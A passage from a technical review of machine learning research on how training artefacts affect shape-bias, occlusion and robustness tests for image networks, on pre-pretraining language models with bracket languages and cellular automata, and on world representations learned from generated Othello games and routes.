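To find out whether the shuffling test misjudges shape bias, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett compared it with a test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using an algorithm called style transfer. A network's shape accuracy is how often it names the cat, and its texture accuracy is how often it names the elephant. The results for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were as follows, in percent:

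| Training | Style transfer: shape | Style transfer: texture | Shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.56 | 26.04 | 13.53 |
| Mixup | 12.02 | 27.77 | 17.81 |
| FMix | 10.40 | 19.90 | 34.53 |
| CutMix | 10.54 | 23.72 | 42.30 |

The shuffling test indicates a difference in shape bias between the CutMix and ordinary networks that the style-transfer test does not. The CutMix networks' high accuracy on shuffled patches is usually taken to mean that they rely on texture, while the ordinary networks rely much more on shape. On the style-transfer images, however, the two kinds of network have almost the same shape accuracy, and the CutMix networks are slightly less accurate on texture.

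However, both shape scores are close to the 6% or so expected from guessing among the test's 16 categories, so a real difference could go unnoticed. Tiny ImageNet also lacks some of the classes that make up those categories. The ImageNet results are more informative. An ordinary network and one trained with FMix had similar accuracy on shape (20.3% and 21.3%) and texture (53.3% and 53.4%), but scored 49.5% and 56.2% on shuffled patches. This difference is much smaller, and it comes from a single network of each kind.

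*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the correct shape for only 4% of the style-transfer test's images when they could choose from all their classes. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed. The test's score may also depend on the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture around the object raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did.

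Kim and colleagues made a replacement test that presents shape and texture in separate images and records how highly a network ranks the correct class. Among the 32 ResNet-50 networks they compared, those trained on mixed or partly masked images used both shape and texture more than the baseline did. If that is right, CutMix networks may do well on shuffled patches partly because they are better at using texture. But Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from each training method, so its results are weaker evidence for those effects.

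### How much of the drop comes from the edges

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested the edges separately. They shuffled an image, copied only the thin lines where its tiles met, and laid those lines over the original, unshuffled image. If edges caused the whole drop in accuracy, this overlay should do as much damage as shuffling. The table gives accuracy for three networks, where 1 is the maximum:

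| Network | 4×4 grid: edges only | 4×4 grid: shuffled | 8×8 grid: edges only | 8×8 grid: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.809 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | 0.957 | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

The edges do considerable damage, but shuffling does more. The modern ResNet's training included mixup, CutMix and random erasing, which blanks out parts of an image. With the 8×8 grid, the edges alone affected the two ResNets almost equally, yet the modern one was five times as accurate on shuffled images, so tolerance for straight edges can't explain its advantage. Learning to recognise objects from fragments might, since CutMix and random erasing both require it. That would be a real skill, but one the network had practised in much the same form as the test. The modern network also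 trained for far longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed images.

Burgert and colleagues still use shuffling to measure reliance on shape and conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. They acknowledge that similarities between training and test distortions may have affected the results for networks trained elsewhere.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) also uses this test. It presents a network trained to have a bias toward edges, and counts the network's steeper drop on finely shuffled images as further evidence that it relies on shape. But a network that relies more on edges may also make more errors because of artificial ones. The edge overlay would help distinguish these explanations.

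Training on a distortion can change what a network relies on, as well as making the distortion familiar. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) trained two networks on shuffled ImageNet images. Both were extremely texture-biased on two measures, including the style-transfer test, whose images contain no shuffled tiles.

### Covering part of the image

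Tests of robustness to occlusion, where part of an object is hidden, have the same problem. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett put large black rectangles on CIFAR-10 images, the interference index was 1.25 for ordinary networks, 0.11 for FMix and 2.20 for CutMix. CutMix had the highest index even though it trains on rectangles. When they filled the rectangles with pieces of other photographs, as CutMix training does, the index for CutMix fell to 0.08, the lowest of the four methods. This suggests that a network adapts to the contents of a patch as well as its outline. On CIFAR-100, however, CutMix had the highest index with photographic patches.

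Some of the benefit of CutMix carries over to black patches. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix networks handled black patches in ImageNet photographs almost as well as networks trained with Cutout, although the CutMix networks had never seen such patches in training.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett proposed a fairer measure, *iOcclusion*, which compares accuracy on training images with accuracy on test images:

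$$\text{iOcclusion}_p = \left|\frac{A(D^{p}_{train})-A(D^{p}_{test})}{A(D_{train})-A(D_{test})}\right|$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and $D^p$ is a dataset with $p$% of each image's pixels covered. A misleading edge should affect training and test images similarly, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should remove most of its effect. If a network can't classify the covered images, its accuracy falls towards chance on both sets and the gap closes. With 30% of the pixels covered, the ordinary networks' gap shrank from 5.5 points to 1.1, giving a score of about 0.2. The gap for FMix grew from 4.6 points to 7.3, giving a score of about 1.6.

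To test iOcclusion, they trained networks with a version of FMix that used only three fixed masks. They expected these networks to be robust to occlusion but still sensitive to unfamiliar edges. The networks' raw accuracy on covered images was 60.8%, close to mixup's 58.7% and well below FMix's 78.0%. The networks' iOcclusion score was 1.20, between those of CutMix (1.09) and FMix (1.46). They wanted this result, but they acknowledge there is no independent standard of robustness to check it against.

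A score above 1 also means that covering the images reduced accuracy more on test images than on training images. That could happen because the network still recognises training images it has memorised. In one experiment, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett gave every training image a random label, so the networks could learn nothing useful about new images. Networks trained with FMix still scored much higher than those trained the ordinary way. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett consider this a strength of the measure, but anyone deploying a model needs to know how it handles new images.

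Interpretability tools that cover parts of an image can also produce misleading results. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that black patches made a ResNet-50 more likely to give answers such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". LIME, which estimates each region's importance by covering different combinations of regions, then gave explanations that were indistinguishable from random ones on a standard test. Retraining with half the patches covered reduced the problem. Vision transformers largely avoid it because they process an image as a set of patches, so researchers can leave some out.

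In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain scan for which covering irrelevant parts changed the model's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. They reduced such errors by adding a linear correction to the model's output scores, and concluded that the bias is often superficial. However, they fit the correction to reproduce the model's prediction for the uncovered scan even when the tumour itself is covered, so it could make some important regions look unimportant.

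### Attacks that resemble mixed images

Robustness to adversarial images also depends on the attack. Yun and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. Accuracy on the attacked ImageNet images was 8.2% for an ordinary network, 11.5% for Cutout, 24.4% for mixup and 31.0% for CutMix. These are large gains for methods that weren't designed as defences, but a network that withstands a single-step attack can still fail against projected gradient descent, which takes many steps.

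Harris and colleagues tried five attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. Mixup did better than CutMix and ordinary training against two of them: uniform random noise and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. They suggest that these attacks produce images similar to mixup's blends, so mixup works as adversarial training for those two attacks.

They also measured worst-case accuracy, where an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack. Suppose a network classifies half of the images correctly only under the first of two attacks, and the other half only under the second. Its accuracy is 50% under each attack, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Worst-case accuracy is the better guide to security because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Neither mixup nor CutMix made the networks more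 robust in general on this measure.

### Artefacts that improve learning

Artefacts that spoil a test can still be useful in training. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett found that an ordinary network's accuracy fell by 25.6 points on FMix images and 12.6 points on mixup images, yet training with FMix gave better results on ordinary images. This conflicts with a common view that good training distortions should produce images natural enough that an ordinary network loses little accuracy on them.

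They also mixed images from different datasets, using only the main dataset's labels. Adding CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10 training raised mixup's accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7%, while adding CIFAR-10 images to CIFAR-100 training lowered it from 74.7% to 72.4%. They argue that both combinations shift the training data by a similar amount, so the effect must depend on which features the artefacts encourage or disrupt. They point out that a single experiment can't establish this in general. Their explanation does fit the results from generated images, where less realistic training sets sometimes produced features that transferred better.

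### Checking a test for familiarity

A simple check is to hide the same image region in several ways, which varies the artefact while removing the same information. For breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares four ways: filling the region with black, white, or the scan's minimum brightness, and blocking it inside the network's attention computation. If the choice changes which explanation method looks best, the test depends partly on how the region is hidden.

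The outline of a masked region can reveal what is hidden even when the mask's colour is changed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks trained with grey patches performed well when large areas of an image were grey. But for some classes, including sunglasses, the networks seemed to recognise the hidden object from the shape of the patch.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on 512 combinations of nine image changes and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. For each corruption, they used a network's last hidden layer to measure its distance from the most similar training distortion. Networks with a closer match generally made fewer errors, and the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for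 12 of the 15 corruptions.

A test can be unfair even if training leaves out its exact distortion, because training may include a similar one. For example, training on overlapping, shifted copies of an image helped networks handle motion blur, which looks similar. Even a small share of similar training images was enough to help. When Mintun and colleagues chose new corruptions that looked unlike the standard ones, training methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, although some still helped.

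This check is harder for models trained on images from across the web, which already include blurred and compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in web images. To see whether the distorted images were still recognisable, they trained one large model further on the same distortions. This raised its accuracy on images covered with stickers from 24.6% to 67.4% but did not improve its accuracy on undistorted images, which went from 99.8% to 99.2%.

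*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that networks trained on objects drawn in fragments had a stronger shape bias in the style-transfer test. Control networks trained on complete contour drawings gained little or nothing, so familiarity with line drawings alone didn't explain the improvement.

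## Transfer experiments from rule-generated data to natural language

Procedurally generated data is a stricter test of what a model can learn from structure alone than mixed, masked or adversarial images, which all begin as photographs. Researchers train a language model on meaningless symbols, such as brackets, and then see whether it learns English faster. Unlike game-playing models trained on random play, which keep playing the same game, these models switch to natural language, so any benefit must come from something their weights retained.

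Vision researchers tried pretraining on synthetic data earlier. Kataoka and colleagues trained image networks on computer-drawn fractals in 2020, and Baradad and colleagues used structured noise in 2021. The learned features transferred well to real images, according to Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Baradad and colleagues argued that artificial images need to share the statistics of natural scenes but don't need to contain the same objects. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Procedural Pretraining*. In 2024, Nakamura and colleagues pretrained a network on altered copies of a single fractal, and after further training on real images it matched networks pretrained on ImageNet.

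### From random weights to English

The language experiments follow the same basic steps:

1. Start with random weights and train the model to predict the next token in rule-generated sequences. This is the pre-pretraining phase.
2. Keep the weights, except for the embeddings and the output layer. These belong to the artificial vocabulary, so they start again from random values.
3. Train the whole model on natural text in the usual way.
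4. Compare its loss on unseen text with that of a model that skipped the first phase.

If both models see the same natural text, the one pre-pretrained on rule-generated data has had extra training. A stricter control gives the other model additional natural text to match the total number of tokens or amount of computation. Some researchers also run a first phase on random strings, to check whether any warm-up would help.

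Transfer experiments usually report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 14 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

### Brackets

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages:

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | One type of bracket, and every bracket closes |
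| k-Dyck | `([{}])` | *k* types, and the last bracket opened closes first |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | *k* types, every bracket closes, but pairs may cross |
| Copy language | `123123` | The second half repeats the first |

In the k-Dyck example, after `([{}` the next token can be `]` or a new opening bracket, but not `)`, because the square bracket is still open. A model has to remember which brackets are open and in what order. English has similar dependencies between distant words. In "the keys that the man lost are here", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words back.

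k-Shuffle Dyck drops the rule that brackets of different types must close in the reverse of the order they opened. A model can handle it by keeping one count for each type of bracket, which transformers learn more reliably than the matching that k-Dyck requires. Hu and colleagues predicted that the best artificial language would have nested dependencies, as English does, and be easy for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer strings, and k-Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions.

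The models had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. The shuffled brackets helped most, followed by k-Dyck, and both did better than a first phase on more web text. The copy language didn't lower the loss at any length of training, and random strings raised it. Training too long on a helpful language also hurt. The best amount of shuffled brackets was the smallest tested, 500 training steps or about 30 million tokens.

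Hu and colleagues tested whether simple statistics explained the benefit by generating imitation bracket data that preserved the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but not the rule. Training on the imitations worked less well than training on the real brackets, although results improved when the imitations preserved the frequencies of longer runs.

In a larger test, a model with a billion parameters reached the control's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the bracket tokens, instead of 1.63 billion, a reduction of 33%. The corresponding difference in loss was only about 0.6%, or 2% in perplexity, because loss falls so slowly late in training that a small improvement takes many tokens.

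The saving is also generally hard to reproduce. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in languages from four families, with two tokenizers and several model sizes. The gains depended heavily on the set-up and the random seed, though they were stable in most of the languages for small models with one of the tokenizers.

### How a cellular automaton becomes text

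A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. In a *neural cellular automaton*, a small neural network supplies the rule. Lee and colleagues turned these grids into training sequences as follows:

1. Fill a 12 × 12 grid at random, giving each cell one of ten states, numbered 0 to 9.
2. Create a small network with random weights and never train it. It looks at a cell and its eight neighbours and picks the cell's next state, with almost no randomness.
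3. Apply the network to every cell to get the next grid, and repeat.
4. Compress the whole run with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If it shrinks to half its size or less, it is too predictable, so throw it away and start again with a new network.
5. Cut each grid into 36 patches of 2 × 2 cells. Four cells with ten states each allow 10,000 different patches, and each patch becomes one token. A patch with the states 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes token 3 + 0×10 + 7×100 + 1×1,000 = 1703.
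6. List the patches row by row, put a marker before and after each grid, and join the grids in order of time.

Each grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds almost 27 successive grids. Every sequence has its own rule. The model can't memorise the rules, so it has to infer the current one from the earlier grids and apply it to the next.

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million of these tokens and then on web text, mathematics or code. Final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower than without the first phase in their main experiments. The table gives the results for models with 1.6 billion parameters:

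| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |

Training on automata data worked better than training on natural text, even when Lee and colleagues increased the natural text to 1.6 billion tokens. The C4 row looks odd, though, because extra web text should help a model predict web text at least a little, and here it didn't help at all. A later replication attempt found a likely reason: restarting the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, between the two phases makes the natural-text control worse. Earlier studies had restarted it, so they may have compared the automata with a weakened control.

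The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On the BigBench-Lite collection, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for one attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%.

The best automata also depended on the text the model trained on next. Web text compresses to about 60 to 70% of its size and code to 32%. Models that then trained on web text gained most from the least compressible automata, while those that then trained on code did best with runs that compressed to 30 to 40%. This suggests that the artificial data should be about as predictable as the real data.

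### Induction heads

A transformer alternates between *attention* layers and *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text using several units called heads. Each head selects which earlier tokens to read from. The MLP layer then processes each position separately.

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose "Ms Okafor" appears in a story and "Ms" appears again a page later. At the second "Ms", the head attends to the token that followed the first one, "Okafor", and makes it more likely as the next word. To do this, the head finds the right earlier position, which is called prefix matching, and copies the token there. Researchers care about induction heads because they seem important for *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing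 its weights.

Lee and colleagues tested attention heads for prefix matching. They showed models a random sequence of automaton tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much attention each head paid to the correct position in the first copy. To get the head's score, they subtracted the attention it paid to that position when a different random sequence replaced the repeat. A head passed if it scored higher than 99% of the heads in models with random weights. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many passing heads as the random models.

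By construction, 1% of the heads in the random models pass, so the figure means about 22% of heads in the trained ones pass. In a model with 24 layers of 32 heads, that is about 170 heads instead of about 8. Training on automata therefore produces something like induction heads. But ordinary training on text produces them too, and Lee and colleagues compared their models only with untrained ones, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained only on text ends up with fewer. They also ran it before the models had seen any natural text, so it doesn't show whether these heads survive training on text.

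The strings in Hu and colleagues' copy language have almost the same form as the repeated sequences in this test, so training on them should reward induction heads more directly than almost anything else. Yet the copy language was the only artificial language that did not help with web text. Either induction heads are not the main source of the other languages' benefit, or the model learns something else from copying that cancels the benefit out.

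Lee and colleagues found one difference that persisted through the second phase. In a model trained only on text, early layers attended to distant tokens and later layers to nearby ones, while the model first trained on automata showed the reverse order. They didn't test whether this reversal caused the lower perplexity.

### Transplanting and resetting components

To find out which weights account for the benefit, researchers can reset one group of weights to random values between the two training phases, or copy only that group into a randomly initialized model. They then train on natural data as usual. The attention layers, for example, were necessary for the benefit if resetting them removes it, and sufficient if copying them alone preserves it.

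Jiang and colleagues first tried this on very small transformers with two layers. The second task was to find a value in a long list of labelled items, and a model with no first phase got 11% right. These were the results, in percent, after three kinds of procedurally generated data:

| First phase | All weights | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
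| Reversing a sequence | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Nested brackets (4 types) | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

The attention layers learned almost everything they needed from copying, but transferring the MLPs along with them hurt performance. This might also explain why the copy language failed in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which transferred all the layers together. With brackets, transferring either component without the other didn't help. The artificial task can therefore affect which components provide the benefit, even when the second task stays the same.

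For natural language, the two main studies disagree:

| | Lee and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Cellular automata | Sorting, removing duplicates, merging lists |
| Amount | 164 million tokens | Up to about 20 million tokens |
| Method | Reset one group of weights | Transplant one group of weights |
| Web text | Resetting attention does most harm, and keeping the MLPs hurts | MLPs alone do better than attention alone |
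| Code | Resetting attention does most harm, and the MLPs matter little | Attention is best for pure code, all weights for code with comments |

Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers and keeping the MLPs was the worst option for web text, but Jiang and colleagues found that transplanting only the MLPs was the best. With transplanted MLPs, Jiang and colleagues' models needed 42% of the usual C4 tokens to match the ordinary model, compared with 55% when they kept all the weights. The two methods are nearly equivalent, so the difference between them can't explain the disagreement by itself.

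The artificial data is a more plausible cause. In an automaton, the model has to learn which patches tend to occur and how they change, and its MLPs may fill up with these facts, which are useless for English. Sorting and merging lists involve fewer such facts, but it is less obvious what MLPs could learn from sorting that would help with English. Jiang and colleagues find their result puzzling because other research suggests that MLPs mainly store factual knowledge, which lists of random symbols can't provide.

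The amount of training may matter as much. Jiang and colleagues got their best results on C4 with 2.1 million artificial tokens, while Lee and colleagues used about 80 times as many. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, found that long training on artificial data can make MLPs too specialised. They trained a model on tasks such as reversing a sequence, then on predicting the properties of molecules written as strings. For four of the five artificial tasks, the benefit grew with more training, peaked and then vanished. When they transplanted only the attention layers, the benefit faded more slowly, and for both kinds of bracket data it didn't fade at all within the range they tested. Transplanting MLPs might therefore go from helping to hurting as the first phase gets longer.

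That explanation is incomplete, because transplanting the MLPs alone lost most of the benefit in Friedemann and colleagues' main comparison too. But molecular strings follow a strict notation and are closer to code than to prose, and Jiang and colleagues also found attention more useful for code. The models also differed in size. Lee and colleagues mostly used models with 1.6 billion parameters, while Jiang and colleagues used 124 million for these tests. The obvious experiment is to train the same model on small and large amounts of each kind of data and transplant the same components each time.

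### Is it only a better starting point?

Pre-pretraining on artificial data might help simply by correcting a poor starting point, without teaching the model any reusable computation. Neural networks are sensitive to the size of their initial weights, and a first phase of training on any data changes those sizes.

When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, the benefit disappeared on nearly all of their small algorithmic tasks. Lee and colleagues initialized a new model with weights that had the same basic statistics as those of a model trained on automata. The new model's perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary model and 16.32 for full pre-pretraining. They also tried a formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers, which gave 17.81.

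These results show that matching a few statistics isn't enough, but they don't show whether the ordinary model was well initialised. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a model with 400 million parameters on 164 million automaton tokens and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity was 5.4% lower than without the automaton data. Lee and colleagues had reported a reduction of 8.6%, and Stern and colleagues attributed the difference to details they had to guess.

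Stern and colleagues then reduced the standard deviation of the random initial embeddings from 1, the value in the original code, to 0.02, a common default. The ordinary model's perplexity improved by 9.0%, a larger improvement than the automaton data had given, and the models with and without automaton data became indistinguishable. They didn't search again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so a small gain from it might still be possible.

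It is strange that the embeddings matter so much, because the pre-pretrained model's embeddings are discarded between the phases. A possible explanation is that a first phase with large embeddings adapts the model's other weights to them. Each transformer layer adds its output to the embedding, so when the embeddings are 50 times larger, the early layers have comparatively little influence until their weights adapt. This adaptation would have to involve more than the size of the weights, or Lee and colleagues' copy of the weight statistics would have worked better. Stern and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

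### When natural text is scarce

Some of the benefit remained with better initialisation. In a second set of experiments, Stern and colleagues trained models with 336 million parameters on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of natural text. They tuned the settings separately for each method and tried three kinds of initialisation. At 50 million and 100 million tokens, both automata and shuffled brackets lowered the loss below that of the best ordinary model. At 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared under the initialisation that worked best there but remained under the other two.

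The model therefore seems to learn something useful from artificial data, but it can learn the same thing from a billion tokens of text. Friedemann and colleagues saw a similar pattern with molecules, where the benefit of bracket training shrank steadily as the number of labelled examples grew from 1,000 to about 108,000.

These experiments added the artificial phase on top of the text training. For the best result with automata at 50 million tokens of text, the model first trained on 500 million automaton tokens, ten times as many. The same compute could instead be used to train on the text several more times.

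### No gain at equal compute

Stern and colleagues therefore fixed the total amount of computation and gave the artificial phase 1, 5 or 10% of it. With only 100 million tokens of natural text available, repeating the text gave a lower loss than any of the artificial datasets. With unlimited text, they compared three budgets, each three times the last, and searched for the best model size for each method. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one byte of text:

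| First phase | Smallest budget | 3 times larger | 9 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Shuffled brackets, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Shuffled brackets, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| C4 web text, 5% | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |

The differences are tiny. The rate at which the ordinary model's loss falls between budgets suggests that cutting its smallest budget by 5% would raise the loss from 0.979 to about 0.982. Using that 5% to train on automata or brackets gave 0.983. The artificial phase was apparently no better here than leaving the computation unused, and perhaps slightly worse.

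In a longer run, Stern and colleagues trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, far more than is usual for its size. Replacing 1% of those tokens with automata or brackets again didn't improve the model. At the smallest budget, the artificial data raised a few benchmark scores, but C4 raised the score on the main benchmark about as much.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested five artificial tasks on models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of mixed text, code and mathematics. The benefits persisted, which seriously challenges the idea that the effect fades with scale. At 3 billion parameters, the tasks saved at least 21 billion tokens. But according to Stern and colleagues, who trained no model larger than 881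 million parameters, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the initialisation fixed. Nobody has yet tested the larger models against the better-tuned baseline.

### What the model forgets

If pre-pretraining builds reusable circuits, the model might be expected to keep some of its skill with the artificial data. Researchers normally can't test this because they discard the artificial vocabulary after the first phase. Stern and colleagues trained models with one vocabulary for both phases, so they could keep measuring the loss on brackets, automata and computer code.

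The models learned each kind of data in the first phase, but their loss on it began to rise as soon as natural text replaced it. A model could lose some of this skill just by learning that brackets and automaton tokens no longer occur. But the models also got worse at code, which this explains less well because code shares most of its tokens with ordinary text.

Mixing 5% artificial data into every training batch prevented the forgetting, and the models kept improving on brackets, automata and code. Their loss on natural text was slightly lower than with a separate first phase, but the difference wasn't significant in every case, so remembering how to predict automata apparently doesn't help much with English.

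### What remains of the claims about circuits

The strongest evidence that circuits survive training on natural language comes from Hu and colleagues. They trained a model on shuffled brackets, then removed the half of its attention heads it needed least for brackets. They recorded which heads remained, restored the full model and trained it on web text. Then they removed the same half, replacing each removed head's output with its average. The model did much better with the remaining bracket heads than with randomly chosen heads or with only the removed half.

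So the heads that mattered for brackets also mattered for English. This is compatible with the forgetting Stern and colleagues measured, because a head can still link distant tokens after the model loses the details of bracket strings. But the head could also have learned a new function. Heads that become important early may stay important whatever the first dataset was, and Hu and colleagues didn't run the same test on a model trained first on natural text.

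The claim that these circuits encode something like grammar has weakened. Hu and colleagues found that all four artificial languages, including the copy language, improved models' scores on a test of telling grammatical sentences, such as "Only Bill would ever complain", from ungrammatical ones, such as "Even Bill would ever complain". Jiang and colleagues also saw gains of one to two points on the same test. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that better performance on other tasks didn't consistently come with better grammar. In Stern and colleagues' experiments with extra compute, neither brackets nor automata clearly improved the grammar score at any amount of text, even where they lowered the loss.

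The component experiments also need repeating, because Lee and colleagues measured the effect of resetting each component in the set-up whose advantage later disappeared with smaller embeddings. Their results may show which weights help a model cope with a poor initialisation, and these could differ from the weights that help when text is scarce. Jiang and colleagues' experiments with shuffled weights are better evidence that the exact arrangement matters, but they used small models on algorithmic tasks.

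A more informative test would train on 50 or 100 million tokens of text with a well-initialised control, since a benefit remains under those conditions. Researchers could count induction heads in both models before, during and after the natural-text phase. If the pre-pretrained model forms these heads earlier and removing them eliminates its lead, that would link the heads to the benefit. If both models have the same heads by a billion tokens, that would also explain why the lead disappears.

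## Models trained on generated games and levels

Models trained on games are easier to study than models trained on English, because researchers can work out the exact position after every move and compare it with what the model represents. Nobody knows exactly what a language model should represent when it reads English, so it is hard to check whether pre-pretraining on brackets leaves it with the right circuits. With games, researchers can also generate training games that no person would play and see how these change the model's representations.

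### Reading an Othello board from the activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move from the earlier ones. It trained on 20 million generated games in which both sides made random legal moves, and it never saw the board or the rules.

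After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. The best two-layer probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for a network with random weights. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20%. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) recount in *MetaOthello* that later researchers found linear probes work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

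The model also uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and its predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

A second model, trained on about 112,000 championship games, did worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. Random games seemed to produce a more accurate internal board than expert games, but the random dataset also had nearly 180 times as many games.

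### Testing more than the next move

A model can predict legal moves without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

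They proposed two stricter tests. The *compression* test uses two different sequences of moves that lead to the same state, so the same continuations should be legal after both. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%. If the model rejects any continuation, it fails the test for that pair. The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model recognises the continuations that are legal after one sequence but not the other.

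Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the routes were all computed. Some were shortest paths, some were shortest paths after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and some were random walks. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones, then counted how often the whole route stayed legal.

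| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal routes, 10% detours | Legal routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The three models differed clearly only on the stricter tests. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time on ordinary test routes, and probes could read the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

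Coverage is a better explanation than quantity, although the random walks had the most data. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so the shortest-path datasets contain few examples of what is legal after one. Quantity alone is an unlikely explanation because there were ten times as many noisy shortest paths as exact ones, and the model trained on them was 17 times as large, but it did almost no better.

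The two Othello models differed even more. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the model trained on championship games scored 0.00. When a quarter of the moves were replaced at random, 97% of the random-game model's games stayed legal, compared with 1% of the championship model's.

### Equal numbers of games

It would be easy to conclude that artificial games are simply better training data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven kinds of language model on both Othello datasets and on smaller samples of each. The table gives error rates for GPT-2 without any earlier language training, when it predicted one move and when it had to produce two in a row:

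| Training games | One move: championship | One move: random | Two moves: championship | Two moves: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% | 78.5% | 76.3% |
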